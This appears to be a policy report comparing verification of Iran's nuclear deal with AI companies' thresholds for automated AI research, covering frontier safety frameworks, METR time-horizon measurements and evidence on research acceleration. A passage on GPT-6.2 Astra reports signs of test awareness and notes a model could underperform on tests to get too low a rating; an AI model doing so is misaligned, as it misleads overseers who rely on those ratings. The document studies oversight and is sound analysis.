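| Monitoring of uranium from the mills onward | Detect sneakout | 25 years |
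| International approval of nuclear-related imports | Detect sneakout | 10 years |
| Rapid return of UN sanctions | Respond | 10 years |

The caps on uranium and centrifuges reinforced each other, because Iran would have had more enrichment left to do and fewer machines to do it with. Brookings calculated that Iran would keep less than 30% of its installed centrifuges and 3% of its enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran also agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to produce less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, and to send that plutonium abroad.

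At the declared plants, the inspectors used electronic seals and instruments that measured the enrichment level continuously. They also monitored the spare centrifuges in storage.

Inspectors needed information from beyond the enrichment plants to detect a sneakout. A hidden plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the deal extended monitoring to the places where Iran produced them. Iran could then have supplied a secret plant only by diverting material or parts from monitored sites or by building a second supply chain in secret. Before the deal, Heinonen had urged that inspectors establish how many centrifuges Iran had and where they were, get full access to the factories that made the parts, and track Iran's purchases of goods with both civil and nuclear uses.

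The import rule also made violations easier to judge. Iran had to buy listed nuclear-related goods through an official procurement channel, with Security Council approval. Any listed purchase that inspectors or intelligence services found outside the channel was a violation, and nobody had to prove what Iran meant to do with the goods.

The deal also set out a procedure for access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. Decisions needed five of the commission's eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together overrule Iran, Russia and China. Critics complained that these 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very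 hard to remove, though that argument is weaker for work that involves no nuclear material.

No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block snapback, the procedure for restoring sanctions. Any party could complain that another was not keeping its commitments. If talks, which could take 35 days, did not settle the complaint, the complaining party could notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not protect Iran by vetoing that resolution, because the veto would bring the sanctions back.

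### Why the negotiators chose a year

The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of one year so that other countries could respond. The official estimate before the interim deal was two or three months, which was too short given the deal's procedures. A dispute over access could take 24 days and the return of sanctions about 65, so together they could use up all of that time. Heinonen thought that confirming a concealed violation would take at least three months. Sanctions also need time to hurt an economy, and governments would want time left in case sanctions failed.

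These considerations justify a breakout time much longer than three months, but not twelve months specifically. A goal of more than a year would have required deeper cuts to a program Iran refused to give up, and a shorter one would have been harder to defend in Washington, as Samore's remark about selling the deal suggests. The one-year goal was a compromise between the time other governments might need and the limits Iran would accept.

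The negotiators also had to agree on how long the buffer would last. According to the Arms Control Association, critics objected that the deal achieved "only" a year, and only for the first decade. Heinonen thought research on more advanced centrifuges was perhaps the greatest threat to the buffer, because they might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the ones Iran was using. The deal restricted this research but did not end it. Once the centrifuge limits expired, Iran could have installed better machines while other parts of the monitoring continued for years.

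### From the US withdrawal to the return of sanctions

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back US sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran had not started a breakout, and the Arms Control Association notes that the country was still fully implementing the deal in January 2019.

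Iran began to exceed the limits that May. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% and running more than 6,100 of its oldest centrifuges, along with several hundred advanced ones. It told the IAEA about each step in advance, and inspectors reported on them. The Arms Control Association saw the steps as an attempt to get the remaining parties to deliver the promised sanctions relief, because they were gradual, open and reversible. They also fit Heinonen's description of a creep-out.

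Detection was therefore immediate, but the response stalled. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council. That August the United States tried to trigger snapback, but nearly all the other members of the council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. The American departure had also weakened the rule on access, because it left the three European governments and the European Union with four votes in the commission, one short of the five they needed.

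In February 2021, Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring and stopped applying the additional protocol, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still have detected an open breakout at the declared enrichment plants, but they no longer had the centrifuge production data they needed to detect a sneakout.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time in almost twenty years, largely over past undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days after that. In August, with Resolution 2231 due to expire on October 18, the three European governments triggered snapback. The sanctions returned in late September after the Security Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept them lifted. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback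 invalid.

As intended, no veto could stop snapback. But the sanctions returned more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and three months after the bombing of the plants they were supposed to restrain.

### Inspections in late 2026

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025. In September it agreed with the agency on a way to resume inspections but abandoned that arrangement in the dispute over the restored sanctions. Iran's older inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force after the 2015 deal expired. Grossi was relying on that agreement when he told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

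A year and a half after the first strikes, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi told the board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The missing uranium includes material enriched to 60%, which the IAEA classes as direct-use. The agency normally aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by November it had been unable to check this material for seventeen months.

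The two sides blame each other. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring confused cause with effect and blamed the victim of an attack. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents the refusal as a reaction to a continuing danger. The danger is real, since nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. It does not explain why Iran has told the agency so little about where its uranium is, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to keep that secret.

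The agency has since lowered its immediate demands. In a November 13 report, it urged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the new enrichment plant at Isfahan was in a tunnel network targeted in the 2025 strikes.

### Did the design fail, or the politics?

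Supporters of the deal can argue that its design worked until politicians abandoned it. While the limits were in force, the estimated breakout time stayed at about a year and inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left first, without having caught Iran in a breakout, and inspectors noticed each of Iran's later steps at once. On this view, a government's decision to ignore favorable findings is not a fault in the verification system.

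This reading has a long history. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that the most serious problems of verification are political. It goes back to the first US plan for eliminating nuclear weapons, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946. The first important dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union was about how controls would relate to elimination, with the amount of inspection secondary. The United States wanted the controls to take effect in stages before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. When the United States and Iran tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021, they also argued over who should move first.

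Critics can reply that a good design has to survive foreseeable political changes. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke any agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran also stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A US withdrawal was therefore likely to reduce the inspectors' access, and the remaining parties had no good way to prevent this. Politics may have left the negotiators with no better design, since a treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

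Snapback was designed to punish a serious violation and was too severe for a small one. A government that used it would bring back all the UN sanctions at once, and could expect Iran to end the extra monitoring in response. The government might then learn less about Iran's program when it most needed to know. This made European governments reluctant to act while Iran's steps were still small. A series of milder penalties might have suited a creep-out better, though US sanctions were already so heavy that more would have added little pressure.

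From January 2016 to May 2019, the limits and the inspections of declared sites worked as intended. But Iran never attempted an open dash for a bomb in those years, so the one-year buffer went untested. The supply-chain monitoring is also hard to assess, because the public record would be the same whether Iran had no hidden program or had one that nobody found.

After 2019, governments could follow the shrinking breakout time in the agency's reports, so the main failure was in their response rather than in the warning they received. The deal limited only kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges, and no government had committed to a specific action if the estimated breakout time fell to nine months and then to three.

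## What thresholds for automated AI research exist today?

The most specific thresholds for automated AI research are ones that AI companies have written for themselves in their frontier safety frameworks, whereas governments negotiated the limits on Iran's nuclear program and international inspectors checked them. The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026.

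| Level | When a model reaches it | Main duties | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stricter security | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new model generation in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Capability or speed |
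| Anthropic, AI R&D | It compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Published risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Speed |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Its use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Speed |
| Google, automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case | Capability |

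### Capability levels and speed levels

OpenAI's High level describes partial automation, in which people still do the research and AI assists them. OpenAI's Critical level and Google's automation level describe full automation. Neither company has a capability level for substantial automation, the stage at which people no longer set the pace of research, although a model might reach one of their speed levels by then. Google also includes a cost condition, so a model that could replace a research team only at several times the expense would not count.

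A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it doubles the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Readers of the February 2026 version pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. On April 2 Anthropic clarified that it meant aggregate capabilities. This makes the threshold harder to reach than if it referred to productivity, because a team that writes code twice as fast still has to wait for chips to run its experiments, so its productivity could double well before its progress does. Anthropic said, however, that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

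OpenAI illustrates its speed test with the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. To meet the test, progress of that size would have to take about four weeks, and OpenAI would have to keep up that pace for several months. Google gives no number for "substantially". OpenAI's threshold is nominally two and a half times as high as Anthropic's, but the actual gap depends on how unusual 2024 was, because OpenAI compares with that year alone and Anthropic with a seven-year period.

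All three companies also require that AI cause the acceleration. Progress can also speed up because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, so someone has to separate AI's contribution from these other causes before declaring that a model has reached a speed level. Enrichment analysts don't have this problem, because a centrifuge's output counts the same whatever the reason for it.

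### What a company has to do at each level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it published the framework. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

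The halt would apply to something OpenAI is trying to build. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to stay in the loop of self-improvement. OpenAI does not plan to stay below the Critical level for good, so the level is best understood as a requirement that the safeguards be ready before the automated researcher is.

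Events in cybersecurity, where the Critical level carries the same duty, give some idea of how a halt might work. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, moved risky work into better isolated systems, and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to know what it would have done based on the evidence about Astra alone.

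In November OpenAI released two models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity. It had paused work based on preliminary evidence, which is to its credit. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, even though it wanted to resume work.

At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the only specific duty is stricter security. OpenAI describes High as an early milestone, by which it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will demand. Stricter security makes a model harder to steal, but it does not reduce how much the model speeds up research.

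Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its research levels, or puts the model to high-risk use inside the company, it must have a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google explicitly exempts further development from this condition and makes no promise to halt it. Having the model carry out Google's own AI research would probably count as high-risk internal use. The safety case would then matter a good deal, but the decision would again be internal.

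Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organization, and aim to keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Google recommends a higher level for models that could fully automate AI research than for those that could only accelerate it, because someone who stole a fully automating model and had enough compute could quickly reach much more powerful systems. Google says this higher level would do much good only if the whole industry adopted it.

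Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed duties. Its first policy, from 2023, made if-then commitments to apply specified safeguards if a model passed a specified capability level. In the post introducing its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained why this had worked less well than it hoped. Models had clearly come near some thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had passed them. In biology, laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also doubted that a single company could implement the safeguards needed at the highest capability levels.

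The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its progress toward them. Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

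Anthropic's threshold, at twice the old pace, is lower than one at five times the pace, but that doesn't simply make it stricter. It leads to reports and reviews, which burden a company much less than stopping work.

Competition can weaken these duties further. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer, and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if models with similar capabilities are no better secured. These clauses are reasonable for a single company, since its restraint achieves little if a rival does the same thing less carefully. But they also let the least careful leading developer influence how much protection the others provide.

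### What the companies have concluded about their own models

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. It launched GPT-6.2 Sol the same day and placed it below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model at the High level that OpenAI has released to the public. The rating implies that OpenAI judges AI to be giving each of its researchers at least the equivalent of a good engineering assistant, but not yet full automation or a fivefold speed-up.

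The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents released with new models, praised OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) for admitting the High rating instead of avoiding it, but he did not expect the added monitoring to be enough where it mattered most. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test could perform below its real ability, which would make its rating too low. In such cases, OpenAI's framework calls for either better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

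Anthropic was less confident when it determined on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold, which was then the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote that ruling this ability out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

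The February verdict is weak evidence of where later Claude models stand on the new threshold, which concerns the pace of progress rather than entry-level work. According to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, METR, which tests AI models, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times the historical trend, or nearly double. But METR's trend may not match Anthropic's baseline of 2018 to 2024, and the faster growth may have had causes other than AI speeding up the research.

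Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. For most dangers, it has to allow for outsiders getting more out of the model than its own testers did. For AI research, it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself, so it may also use information about how far AI has accelerated its own work. This probably gives better evidence than a test could, but it leaves Google alone holding much of the evidence for its verdict, whereas the IAEA could take its own measurements in Iran's plants.

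### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the Critical level would take effect too late, that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it.

The post argues that the speed test would apply too late. If "several months" means six, and research jumps straight from its 2024 pace to five times that pace and stays there, the post estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the threshold applied. That rounds up from two and a half years, but the assumptions are generous to OpenAI. Any acceleration on the way to fivefold would add to the total, and the post expects that research would soon speed up further, to ten or twenty times the 2024 pace. It dismisses the alternative test, a superhuman research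 scientist, because a model that already does AI research better than the best people leaves no time to prepare.

The objection about lateness holds unless OpenAI chooses to act before its own rule requires it. The speed test requires several months of fast progress, so it can be confirmed only afterward. The High level comes much earlier, but there OpenAI has to improve its security, not slow down. Nothing obliges OpenAI to wait for the speed test, and in August it slowed its training when a model only might have been Critical in cybersecurity. But OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and testers can look for signs of this before a release.

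The post addressed self-certification by comparing the tracked categories in OpenAI's safety document for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Outside organizations, including US and UK government institutes, had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work as assessors inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure site, a way to resolve disputes, rules on conflicts of interest and terms for publishing the results. The assessors are to evaluate whether models behave as intended and whether the safeguards and monitoring work. They could learn much that bears on self-improvement, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

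The objection about measurement is the hardest to answer. OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. According to the post, even the best-measured trend, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for initial training, is uncertain by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates that these methods double efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, where progress is harder to measure. A real fivefold acceleration could therefore be hard to distinguish from estimation error.

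The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives some support to this criticism. It lists sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists a section on tests for the High level and one on additional assessments, but none devoted to Critical.

In September 2026, OpenAI started publishing figures on the pace of its internal research, and in November it added measures of how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a general index of capabilities. An index like this could be used to quantify a generational improvement, but OpenAI would still have to write that number into its framework and specify how long "several months" is.

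Huxiu reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to stay within a shared capability limit expressed in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A company can calculate perplexity for every model it trains, without waiting months to see how fast progress has become. But the figure depends on the text used in the test, so results from different companies are not comparable. A company that respected the limit could also lose ground to one that did not.

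The critics propose replacing the Critical level with a two-month time horizon, judged by an independent body. They chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. They admit the figure is somewhat arbitrary. When they wrote, they hoped the industry had about two years before a model would reach the threshold. Their threshold is easier to state than OpenAI's and could take effect before a fivefold acceleration. It may not be much easier to measure, because someone would have to assemble tasks that take skilled people two months and have checkable answers.

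In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The November verdicts still used the High and Critical levels.

### What governments require

Governments have mostly required companies to have thresholds without choosing what those thresholds are. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call on frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. Published frameworks let the public compare what a company does with what it promised, but the company can still set a high threshold or commit to doing little when it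 is reached.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the auditors examine the evidence behind capability verdicts, they could address the complaint about self-certification better than assessors invited by a single company, but they would still need a threshold defined precisely enough to check.

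In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. These bans are capability thresholds, but they impose a much stronger duty than any company has accepted. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The effect of that ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. It would not affect present research if it covered only systems that design their successors with full autonomy, but it would prohibit much of what the leading companies do every day if it covered any AI that helps build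 better AI.

A group of California nonprofits is asking a court to impose similar limits. According to EconoTimes, their complaint names seven legal entities belonging to five groups of developers. It seeks to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

### Does any threshold use time remaining?

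None of the three companies has committed to act when the estimated time to a dangerous end point falls below a stated minimum. Google comes closest with what it calls alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before Google next assesses it. If progress becomes so fast that the safety buffer looks too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

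Google's buffer has a similar purpose to the IAEA's timeliness goals, but the IAEA publishes its goals in months and Google doesn't say how long its buffer is. If a model triggers the alert while Google judges that the model's capabilities are still far from the critical level, the company can move the alert threshold.

The tests in Anthropic's early policy were supposed to leave a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model should stay below the dangerous level even if its developers increased effective compute sixfold. (Effective compute takes account of better methods as well as more chips.) The buffer was defined in terms of effective compute, but anyone who knew how fast that was growing could have converted it into months.

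In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly as models grew, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In the same revision it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Better tests are a good reason to wait, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

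A speed threshold cannot replace a time limit, because a developer whose rate of progress has doubled may be a few months or many years from a dangerous end point, depending on how far it still has to go. Anthropic's threshold would apply equally in both cases.

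## How far is AI research automated now?

Analysts estimating Iran's breakout time started from inspectors' measurements of its enriched uranium and counts of its centrifuges, so they argued mostly about what Iran could do with them. An estimate for AI research would have to start from how much of the work AI already does and how much that speeds up research. In late 2026 the leading companies are at the stage of partial automation, but it is unclear how far into it they are, because tests, company records and staff estimates give very different answers.

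### Time horizons

METR published its latest time horizons on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. The paper estimates that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months.

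METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method for an older set of tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The older set had over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few long tasks.

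METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who don't know the project, and they take longer than someone who works on it every day. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that a model can do half of what a researcher does in 27 hours. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

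Automatic scoring can also make the work look more useful than it is. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

Benchmarks may greatly overstate what AI can do in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap could come from how the human work was timed, since company staff know the project and need less time than METR's contractors, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 33. A breakout estimate based on the benchmark figures would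 therefore place the companies much closer to substantial automation than one based on their internal figures.

### Tests against skilled people

Models now often do better than people on narrower research tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. IFP cites a long-running Anthropic experiment in which models significantly outperformed people given the same amount of time to speed up another model's training.

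IFP also describes a more open-ended test by Anthropic, in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This is some of the better evidence that AI can do more than write code on request. But the comparison group was only two people, and the models could quickly check whether an idea had worked using a numerical score, which researchers don't have when they decide what to study next year.

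METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

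Earlier work by METR is consistent with this. Its original time horizon study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up found that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Training methods probably explain part of this. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

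*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes results that OpenAI published for its own research work. Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running models that have already been trained.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of developing an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. A milestone like this therefore doesn't provide the success rate across all research work, which a breakout estimate would need.

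### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

The companies' own records show large increases in output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. But code is only part of research, and each line may be worth less when there is more of it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold increase implied about each researcher's total output. Kwa concluded that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

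Replies to Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong show that the effect of faster coding depends on how far code can replace other work. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI cannot speed up, and that every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must then mean either that staff are using code in place of other work, for instance by trying an idea instead of thinking it through, or that much of the code adds little. Another reply described the first possibility in product development, where the writer's team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

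Staff estimates are higher still. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR, which was then studying the company from the inside, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

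The two figures can both be right. Anthropic noted in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a gain in individual productivity does not produce an equal gain in the speed of overall progress. Faster coding does not shorten the wait for chips or for the end of a training run, and a researcher may run ten quick experiments without learning anything useful. As AI takes over the fast parts of the job, the slow parts make up more of what remains, so further gains in coding speed matter less. OpenAI likewise cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures on code and experiments.

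Employees may also misjudge their own speed. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

METR has found that randomized trials, normally a reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work, no longer work well for this purpose. In its first trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part in the follow-up, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk working without it. The trial therefore left out some of the work where AI helped most, so its raw results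 probably understated the gain. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time each task takes a poor measure of how much they get done.

### Has progress sped up?

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models should eventually arrive faster. Three series of measurements are relevant to this, and they at first seem to disagree.

| Series | What it covers | Change in pace |
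|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, as of August 2026 | Benchmark scores of models from many developers | No recent speedup |
| Anthropic's version of the index, as of October 2026 | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, as of November 2026 | How well OpenAI's models predict unseen code before later training | 7.1 times as steep since February 2026 |

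Epoch AI, which tests models independently, detected an acceleration in AI progress when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speedup appeared on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but it cautioned that all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no further speedup as of August 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, however, its Mythos models were on a new, steeper trendline.

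The second series comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of an AI company so far. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimate as 1.9 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

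METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The finding depends largely on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Results from the newer internal models continue to rise steeply, which makes a lasting change in the growth rate more likely.

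A plausible explanation gives AI a much smaller role. nostalgebraist (2024), in the continuing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's models also roughly doubled their rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index, but in 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause, and the usual explanation is reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

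This would also explain why Epoch AI saw no new speedup in the field as a whole. OpenAI had set the pace since 2024, and Anthropic was catching up. METR's 80% estimate is evidence against this explanation, but METR based it partly on evidence that readers cannot examine. Time should make the two explanations easier to distinguish. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve. If the cause is a technique that arrived late, the pace should rise once and then hold steady.

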